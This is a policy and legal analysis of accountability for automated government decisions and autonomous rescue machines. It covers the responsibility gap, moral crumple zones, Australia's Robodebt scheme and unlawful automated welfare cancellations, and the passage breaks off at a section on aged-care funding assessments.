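# Autonomous AI decisions in regulation and disaster rescue, and who answers for them

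## When a machine decides: basic terms and the accountability problem

Public agencies use computer systems to help decide who receives a welfare payment, how much care an older person gets and which medical treatments public insurance will cover. Engineers are building drones and robots that choose and carry out actions in fires, floods and earthquakes. An *automated decision* is a decision affecting a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. An *autonomous system* chooses an action and carries it out without a person's approval. If an official wrongly stops a payment, or a rescuer searches the wrong house, the people harmed know whom to ask for an explanation. But when a machine makes the same mistake, the work behind it is divided among legislators, programmers, managers, contractors and operators, and perhaps none of them looked at the case.

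### Four arrangements of person and machine

How much a machine does by itself depends on a person's role in its decisions. Two hypothetical cases help distinguish the possible roles: an agency's system for stopping benefits, and a drone that carries life jackets over a flooded town.

Some systems only advise, and a person decides. In a benefits office, the system flags a claimant whose declared income does not match the tax records, and an official reads the file and makes the decision. In a flooded town, software marks the roofs where a drone's camera has picked up people, and the crew chooses where to fly. Accurate advice can still leave out what matters most. SAPEA, a group of European science academies, points out in its review for the European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), that satellite images show how far a flood reaches but not how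 many people it has trapped without safe drinking water.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The agency's system writes the cancellation letter and holds it until an official agrees. The drone picks a roof and hovers until its pilot confirms the drop. This safeguard depends on the approver's attention, and people show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

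A *human on the loop* watches the system act and can step in. The letters go out every night, and an official who spots a bad one can *override* the system, replacing its decision with their own. For rescue, *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a hypothetical earthquake in which drones map the ground while robots clear debris, deliver supplies and rescue casualties. A single operator sets priorities and overrides the machines in critical situations. One person could hardly follow all those machines at once, so much of what the machines do would go unseen.

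In other cases, the system decides and acts alone. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on automatic cancellations of income support made without considering the job seeker's circumstances. In disaster rescue, a firefighting drone in the XPRIZE Wildfire trials must find and put out a fire without a pilot choosing its moves.

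These labels describe what the designers intended. An official who has half a minute for each file formally approves the decisions but in practice only watches the system. Official terms are even less precise. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, uses "automated decision making" in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) even for systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data. But it asks for express authority in legislation when the system itself makes the decision, so the distinction between advising and deciding matters legally.

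### Fixed rules, learning systems and agents

The software behind any of these arrangements may be quite simple. A *fixed-rule program* applies if–then instructions that people wrote in advance. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Engineers train a *machine-learning system* on many examples, adjusting it until its outputs fit them. SAPEA does not count static rule programs as AI. The distinction matters less to the people affected, since a fixed calculation can do harm on a national scale, as Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme did.

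An *AI agent* plans and takes a series of steps towards a goal, using software tools or machines. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift in government from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. An agent told to clear a backlog of building permits might request documents, search a land register and issue the permits without the official who instructed it approving any individual step.

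For accountability, a great deal turns on whether anyone can look inside the system and find the mistake. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the difference. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line, find the faulty statement and replace it, so every error is ultimately a person's error. A neural network, the usual kind of learning system, stores what it has learned as *weights*, numbers that set the strength of connections between its units. Engineers find out what it knows by feeding it test cases and watching the output, and they have no list of what it failed to learn. (Researchers have since learned to read parts of such networks, though far from all.)

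Accountability is even harder to assign when a system keeps learning while in use. Matthias describes sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the control software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, then unlearn this when the conference ends. It does both by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation and no programmer can remove them beforehand.

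### Why a rule is safer to automate than a discretion

Testing a system helps only if there is a right answer to test against, and that depends on what the law requires. If a law grants a pension to anyone over a certain age with savings below a certain sum, two officials with the same facts must reach the same result. A tester can therefore run a thousand made-up applicants through the program and compare each outcome with the statute.

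*Discretion* is the freedom the law gives a decision-maker to weigh circumstances and choose among outcomes. Legislators grant it so that agencies can suit each decision to the person. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a statute usually signals discretion with wording such as "may" or "fit and proper person". OPC adds tests of whether someone has made reasonable efforts. Under such provisions, two careful officials can weigh the same facts differently and both stay within the law. In a program with fixed criteria, the weights are set before anyone applies. Lawyers use the term *fettering* a discretion for applying set criteria inflexibly to a case that deserves a decision on its merits.

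Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded in 2004 that systems that make decisions, rather than help a person make them, are generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. Two decades later, the Ombudsman still tells agencies to avoid automating discretionary decisions until they have independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion personally.

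Many real decisions mix the two. Cutting a payment after a missed appointment applies a simple rule, but if the law exempts people with a reasonable excuse, someone must also judge the excuse. A sliding scale is therefore more useful than a sharp line. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), an earlier version of its advice, offered one in which the risk of automating a decision rises with the amount of human cognition it requires.

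Rules are safer to automate, but automating them still carries risks. One that OPC lists is a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short time. A clerk who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong, while a program with the same misreading gets every such case wrong. The program's mistake is a *systemic error*, meaning one fault in a rule, program or dataset that repeatedly produces the same wrong result.

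Few rescue decisions can be reduced to a rule. SAPEA found that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks, such as assessing damage from satellite images, but is not yet well suited to new situations or to choices that involve moral trade-offs. Deciding whom to reach first in a collapsed street involves such a trade-off.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word can mean little more than good behaviour. Under this definition, which is narrow enough to check against a case, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

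When a benefit is wrongly stopped, this means asking who answers (say, the head of the department), to whom (a parliamentary committee), for what (switching the system on without testing it) and with what consequence (a reprimand, or the loss of the job). The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything, but can expose a failure that parliament then takes up with the minister. Some consequence must be possible, though, or the actor is only supplying information. Publishing source code also does not by itself make an agency accountable, because openness, according to Bovens, does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

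When Australian legislation lets a computer make decisions, OPC requires the legislation to identify a person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them. This is usually the minister or a senior official. The law then treats the computer's decisions as that person's own, so they have to answer for a decision even if they have never heard of the case.

*Liability*, by contrast, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it. An insurer can pay the family of a flood victim without anyone explaining what the drone did. Moral blame is also different, because it depends on what a person knew and chose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of toxin that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is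 not to blame for them. She may still have to explain to an inquiry how she handled the tube.

Correcting an error is a separate matter. Cranefield and Oren's literature survey lists four remedies that can follow an account of a failure: putting the individual case right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and changing laws or procedures so that the failure does not recur. If an agency repays one claimant but does none of the rest, the faulty rule stays in use.

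### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Even when the forum summons the right person, that person may truthfully reply that they could not have known. Matthias argued that learning machines will make this reply common. On his account, we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from maker to user. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

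Now take a Mars rover that learns. It films each stretch of ground, stores the image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to steer. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the rover chose its path partly from experience it gathered after landing. This is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed.

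Adding a human supervisor does not always solve the accountability problem, because some machines are used where no person can do the job. Matthias gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The same holds for much of rescue, where people send a machine because nobody can get there, or because nobody can decide fast enough.

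The argument does not apply to fixed-rule programs, since people wrote every line and can read it. When a fixed-rule welfare program goes wrong, the difficulty is more often the *problem of many hands*. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the hard part was working out how much responsibility each one bore. Unlike the rover, many learning systems stop learning before they enter service, so their makers can at least test the version that people will use.

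In practice, people usually blame someone for a disaster. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined whom they choose. A *moral crumple zone* is the human nearest to a failed system, who takes the blame for events they barely controlled while the technology keeps its reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

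Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in March 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the car's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was unlikely to be at fault, while the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge. The driver bore some blame because she had been looking down before the impact, but her job required her to wait through long stretches of nothing and then take over at the last moment, which people do badly.

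The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had months to trace it to the software before the press covered the story. Elish studies a handful of famous accidents, so her work can show how a crumple zone forms but not how often. Her warning applies to humans in and on the loop, because a person beside the machine gives the public someone to blame, whether or not that person could have prevented the harm. Researchers have run experiments with drones and rescue robots to see how well such overseers catch errors.

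The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues, against Matthias, that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car, but she is still responsible because she knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. An officer who arms a child soldier is in much the same position when the child kills civilians. People who deploy an autonomous system cannot predict which accident will happen or when, but they know what kinds of accident it can cause, or had a duty to find out. A responsibility gap can remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

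This reply is persuasive for public bodies, which choose their systems deliberately and have time to test them. But it requires care in identifying who chose the system. The chapter's culprits include the occupant of a self-driving car, who is the nearest human but knows little about the software, and so looks uncomfortably like one of Elish's crumple zones. In a welfare agency, the argument applies to the executives who bought the system, set its limits and switched it on, not to the clerk at the screen, who did not choose it.

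### Appeals, and decisions that nobody can appeal

Those executives can hardly plead ignorance if they know how often the system errs. Take an invented agency whose system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. That is 2,000 people. If 5% of the people wronged appeal, the agency hears from 100 of them:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100

Even if all of these appeals succeed, they correct 100 errors and leave 1,900. A manager who judges the system by successful appeals will see 100 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, or 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. Preventing errors does far more good. Halving the error rate to 1% would leave 950 errors uncorrected if the same share of wronged people appealed and won. Appeals alone could achieve that only if more than half of the people wronged appealed and won.

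When all 2,000 errors come from one faulty rule, investigating one appeal can uncover the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore wants agencies to have a way to measure how far an error has spread and correct the affected cases on their own initiative.

People trapped under rubble cannot appeal against the order in which a robot searches for them. Cranefield and Oren describe a hypothetical earthquake in which a robot carrying supplies gives way to one on a casualty rescue, takes a detour and meets an obstacle that is missing from its map. The delay lasts several hours, and the wounded who are waiting get much worse. The operator questions the robots afterwards and discovers that a rule allowed a special mapping flight only if the existing map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator sends the supplies by air and lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots.

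Then the operator orders more frequent mapping and postpones the drones' maintenance to make room for it. Several drones fail within days, and a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician. Everyone in the story answers to someone, and the rules improve each time, but this cannot make up for the hours the wounded have lost.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to give more scrutiny to decisions that could do serious harm than to those they can easily reverse, and to plan how they will repair mistakes. For a rescue machine, most of that scrutiny has to come before launch, when people decide which tests it must pass, what it may do without human approval, and who can stop it.

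## Australia's automated welfare debts and payment cancellations

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly demanded money back from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme's software followed fixed rules and worked as its designers intended, but the rule they gave it had no basis in social security law. A second fixed-rule system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, cancelled job seekers' payments under a rule that was lawful until Parliament changed the law in 2022, and nobody updated the software to match.

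### How income averaging created false debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which was then part of the Department of Human Services and is now part of Services Australia. Employers report to the tax office what they paid each worker over a year, or part of one, without breaking it down by fortnight.

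Robodebt compared the two sets of records. Where the tax office had a higher figure than the person had reported, the program could use *income averaging*, dividing the tax office's figure evenly across all the fortnights the employer's record covered. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average in each fortnight.

Suppose someone works for the first half of a year and earns A$13,000, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. They then lose the job, claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully report no earnings. The employer's record covers the whole year, so the program spreads the money over 26 fortnights:

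13,000 ÷ 26 = 500

On this calculation the person earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. To see how that becomes a debt, take a simplified income test in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight:

(500 − 100) × 0.50 = 200 a fortnight

200 × 13 = 2,600

The program sends a debt notice for A$2,600 to someone who owes nothing. In many cases the department also added a 10% recovery fee, which here would be A$260. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay never varied, but people who claim benefits have often just lost a job, just found one or worked irregular shifts.

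Officials had sometimes used averages before 2015, but an officer investigated each discrepancy and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do most of that work. The department sent them a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, which might be several years old. Anyone who still had their payslips could enter the real amounts. If they had moved house and never saw the letter, or could no longer get the payslips, the program used the average and raised the debt. Without an officer on each case, the department increased these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week in late 2016.

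Social security law required the department to have evidence of an overpayment before it demanded money, but the scheme left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Neither an annual average nor an unanswered letter is evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The debts would have been equally unlawful if an official had calculated them the same way by hand.

Automation spread the error to hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission that later examined the scheme wrote that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

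Centrelink collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The government claimed about A$1.76 billion it had no right to and collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people. Canberra Daily reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

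### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law and that Parliament would have to amend it. In early 2015 the Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, presented it to Cabinet as a budget measure that needed no new legislation.

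In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The department dropped the debts in those cases without appealing, but kept using averages to calculate others. Tribunal decisions at that level were private and did not bind later cases, whereas an appeal might have led to a public court ruling.

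The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in early 2017, and a senior official misled the office about the scheme's legal position. In its report, the office asked for clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not say that the debts were unlawful. Averaging continued for another two and a half years.

In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised. The same year, the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with that department's chief lawyer.

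Litigation ended the practice. With help from Victoria Legal Aid, Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. Deanna Amato sued in June. The department had already taken her tax refund towards a supposed debt, so the court still had a dispute to resolve. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government stopped raising such debts in November and conceded Amato's case. With both sides' consent, the Federal Court declared the demand on her invalid because the department had no material that could show she owed the money.

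### Refunds and settlements

The government announced refunds in 2020. A class action for the victims also sought compensation, and in June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but on the evidence he had, he thought ministers and senior officials were more likely to have blundered than to have known the debts were unlawful.

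The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, then obtained internal documents and questioned ministers and officials in public. The victims' lawyers used this evidence to reopen the case, now alleging *misfeasance in public office*, a civil wrong in which an official knows that an act is beyond their power, or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026.

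Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether anyone had committed misfeasance. The Commonwealth pays with taxpayers' money, and the officials who built and defended the scheme contribute nothing. The settlements deal with liability but leave open who should be held personally responsible.

### Who was held responsible, and by what standard

Holmes reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. One called for a legal framework for automated decisions, which a 2026 bill takes up. A royal commission can compel evidence and make findings about people, but it cannot punish them. Holmes therefore used a sealed chapter to refer individuals to other bodies, and the government has since released that chapter.

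The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 people, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct. The penalties for those still employed did not include dismissal, and those who had left could not be penalised.

Six people were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption among ministers and officials. They were five public servants and Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The commission at first declined to investigate. After complaints, the Inspector, who oversees the commission, examined that decision. According to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford additional information*, the Inspector found in October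 2024 that the Commissioner had declared a conflict of interest but had not sufficiently withdrawn from the decision, and classed this as officer misconduct. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals, and the commission opened an investigation in April 2025. It took evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that four had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* ties each finding to a particular deception:

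- Mark Withnell, general manager of business integrity at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

Neither finding is about the debts themselves. The commission did not set out to re-examine the whole scheme and did not have to decide who was to blame for it. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), it accepted that two colleagues might have persuaded Withnell by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation. It still found that he performed his duties dishonestly by misleading the other department, though the circumstances might reduce his moral culpability.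 On this reasoning, an official could be corrupt despite sincerely believing in the scheme, and carelessly letting an unlawful scheme run would not necessarily be corrupt.

The Royal Commission had referred Morrison for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. The finding that he was not corrupt does not settle whether, as a minister, he should have asked why a proposal that lawyers had said needed legislation no longer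 did.

To find corrupt conduct, the commissioner must be "comfortably satisfied" on the balance of probabilities, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) explained in a report on another investigation. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission concluded that the admissible evidence against Withnell and Wilson fell short of that, and it did not refer either of them to prosecutors. Part of the difficulty was that key admissions people made to the commission's investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial, a rule that makes it easier to find out what happened but harder to punish anyone for it.

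Senior managers took the blame, and investigators could show what they had said and to whom. Elish's moral crumple zone would suggest that blame would fall on the clerks closest to the automated system. Two corruption findings are still a small result for a scheme of this size. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, welcomed the findings but asked for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

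### A discretion that nobody exercised

Another welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was operating unlawfully while the Royal Commission was still at work. It began in July 2018 and penalises people on income support who do not meet their *mutual obligations*, the tasks they must complete in return for payment, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and Services Australia makes the penalty decisions. Contracted employment services providers deal with most job seekers from day to day.

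A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider interviews them, and after five Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their requirements. If it decides they can, they enter the Penalty Zone. There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the payment stops altogether, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

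Until April 2022, officials had little to decide at that last step. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary, who heads the department, "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had persistently failed and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment with their provider but turns up later the same day.

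According to the Ombudsman, a Services Australia official considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure on the computer. The software then cancelled the payment immediately. It had no step at which anyone could decide against cancelling, and officials did not consider the new question of whether to cancel before they proceeded. A diagram of this process would appear to show a human in the loop, since a person took part in every case, but that person decided only whether there was an excuse.

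The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations under this provision were unlawful from April 2022 to July 2024 and affected 964 people. A later count put the number of decisions at 985, because some people lost their payment more than once.

### How two agencies missed one word

The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice better, so it planned no changes to its processes or software. But the law depended on the wording the department had asked Parliament to enact, and that wording gave officials a broad new freedom.

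The department's policy staff thought the legal staff understood how the automated process worked, while the legal staff thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. The legal staff had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. Either group could have discovered the problem by describing the process to the other.

When Services Australia was shown a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". The two agencies met four days after the query, and the department then wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman saw no record of any further concern and judged that Services Australia had accepted the department's account too readily.

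Later tests could not catch the mistake because the department tested the software against its *business rules*, the written instructions that programmers work from. If those rules reflect an outdated law, a program can pass every test and still break the current one. Services Australia also checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they did not see the cancellations as errors.

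The same 2022 Act also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias in digital employment services. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Royal Commission reported on the automated debts, so that it would match the government's wider plans for automated decisions. The Ombudsman said the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

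Two software errors also kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. One dated from the framework's launch and the other from policy changes in December 2020. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In a review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

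### Ten months to stop

The unlawful cancellations went unnoticed for about 17 months. In September 2023, outside lawyers pointed out the problem while advising the department on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the final advice arrived in September.

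The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped at the first warning, when the risk was still uncertain, but judged that the March 2024 draft gave it enough certainty to act. By carrying on after that, the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. It made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations, and briefed the Ombudsman only in late November. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation.

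Despite the pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a separate provision, section 42AM, which applies when someone whose payment is on hold does not get back in touch within four weeks. The software counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure, but by law they started from the later notice telling the person to reconnect, so people had two days fewer than they should have. The department also paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024.

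Those 45 are only the people affected after the July pause. The dating fault went back to December 2020. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* invites claims from people who lost payments under section 42AM between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy network of legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The people in the claim period may not all have lost money because of the missing two days. But the provision was used for more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, so the final number may be far larger than the 964 and 45 in the Ombudsman's report.

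### Repayment, and who had to prove the loss

First Nations people made up 46% of those who unlawfully lost payments under the persistent-failure provision, but only 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Nearly a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The software cancelled every payment that reached the final step, so the imbalance must have arisen earlier, from people's circumstances or from decisions by providers and officials about demerits and excuses.

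Those earlier decisions often relied on files with little information. The Ombudsman's staff watched Services Australia interviews and saw that the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met. In one three-month period in 2024, 61% of findings that a person was not capable of meeting their requirements relied on newly disclosed information. Adding a discretionary step to the software would not have been enough, because an official cannot consider a person's homelessness if the provider never recorded it and the person does not mention it.

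The department reviewed each of the 964 cases and offered compensation only where it found that the person would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payments for 651 people, totalling A$936,124.80. That is about A$1,440 each, or roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost.

The department argued that its compensation scheme pays for actual loss, and that someone whose payment an official would lawfully have cancelled anyway was no worse off when a computer cancelled it unlawfully. The Ombudsman was not persuaded, because the payments had stopped without lawful authority and people had gone without money for basic needs. Nobody can say with much confidence how an official would have used the discretion in 2022, since no official was using it then.

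The Ombudsman objected most strongly to the burden placed on the people whose payments had been cancelled. Those who were refused compensation could send in more information, and anyone with further losses, such as interest on borrowed money, had to make a separate claim. The first letter they received did not give the date of the unlawful cancellation. Of the about 313 people for whom the department had not recommended payment, 54 supplied more information. The Ombudsman concluded that it was unfair to ask people for old evidence three years after the agency's mistake. Recipients of Robodebt letters had faced much the same demand, although this time the government was deciding whether to pay them.

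No individual has had to answer for the framework as Withnell and Wilson did for their conduct. The law treats the computer's decisions as the Secretary's own, so formal responsibility clearly lay with the Secretary. The Ombudsman's opinion that both agencies had acted contrary to law carried no penalty, but it came with recommendations, which the agencies accepted.

### The return of penalties in October 2026

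In December 2025 the government funded a broader compensation programme and promised to add human decision-makers to the process. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that officials would consider each job seeker's circumstances, including family violence and the risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment for mutual obligation failures.

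Some of the paused penalties returned on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel payments under section 42AM when people do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. The persistent-failure provision behind the 964 unlawful cases and the other penalties that reduce or cancel payments remain paused. The department expects to bring them back in early 2027.

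That August, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, set out the government's case in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He argued that Parliament had enacted these penalties, that the department had a duty to run the system within the law, and that an indefinite pause would leave part of that law unused. He made the October date conditional on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The department says it has since corrected the dates in the software and rewritten the notices to explain what people must do and by when. People have five business days to respond before a suspension, and four weeks after it to reconnect or give a valid reason.

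This case is strongest for the dating fault, because a test can show whether the program now counts the four weeks correctly. Provisions that need a person's judgement are harder to repair, and the department has held them back. Duggan told a Senate committee that they needed longer because they were more complex, Shepparton News reported. But in his August statement, he discussed the promised human involvement in connection with the penalties that are still paused. People facing a section 42AM cancellation may be less protected than the December promise suggested.

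Five advocacy groups on the department's own reference group opposed the restart. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They also said that callers to its customer service line routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties, and that automated payment suspensions had continued throughout the reviews. They want the whole framework abolished, so no repair would fully satisfy them. But some of their complaints are easy to check. For example, the Digital Protections Framework that Parliament required in 2022 was still a draft when the cancellations resumed, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was considering comments on it.

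### A rule that was never lawful and a program that fell behind the law

Robodebt and the persistent-failure cancellations call for different checks. Robodebt was unlawful from its first day, but the cancellations became unlawful on 8 April 2022, without any change to the code.

Testing the software would not have exposed the fault in Robodebt, because the program did what its specification required. A legal review before launch could expose it, and the lawyers' review in 2014 did. But the government had no way to ensure that their advice reached Cabinet when the officials promoting the scheme did not want it to. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, a legal review at the 2018 launch would have passed the automatic cancellation, because the law then used the word "must". The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test a system against the legislation whenever they modify it, and to monitor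 its decisions throughout its life. The testing requirement would not have helped here, because nobody modified the system when the law changed. To catch such faults, an agency needs a record of which legal provision each step of a program applies, so that someone checks the code when a provision is amended.

Blame is also easier to assign when somebody hid something. Investigators of Robodebt could compare what officials knew with what they told others. In the payment cancellations case, the Ombudsman described colleagues who each assumed the other team had understood, a small example of the problem of many hands. The earlier mistakes were probably honest, but the decision to keep cancelling payments after March 2024 is harder to excuse, because by then the department had the Royal Commission's report, a written legal warning and the power to stop.

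In both cases unfinished legal advice gave officials time. The 2018 Clayton Utz advice remained a draft while Robodebt continued for another year, and the department responsible for the framework waited almost four months after receiving its own draft. While the law was uncertain, pausing cancellations risked far less harm than continuing them. If the department had paused and the lawyers had then found the cancellations lawful, it would have paid some people about a month's benefit that it could have withheld. By continuing, it took that month's income from people who were already living below the poverty line.

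## Australia's aged-care assessment tool and the missing human override

Since 1 November 2025, a formula has set how much government-funded help an older person in Australia gets at home. A trained assessor interviews the person but cannot replace the formula's result, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong. The software that cancelled job seekers' payments left out a choice that the law gave officials, whereas in aged care the government took the choice out of the law itself.

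The formula is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire run by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Most of the dispute concerns Support at Home, the programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

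### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

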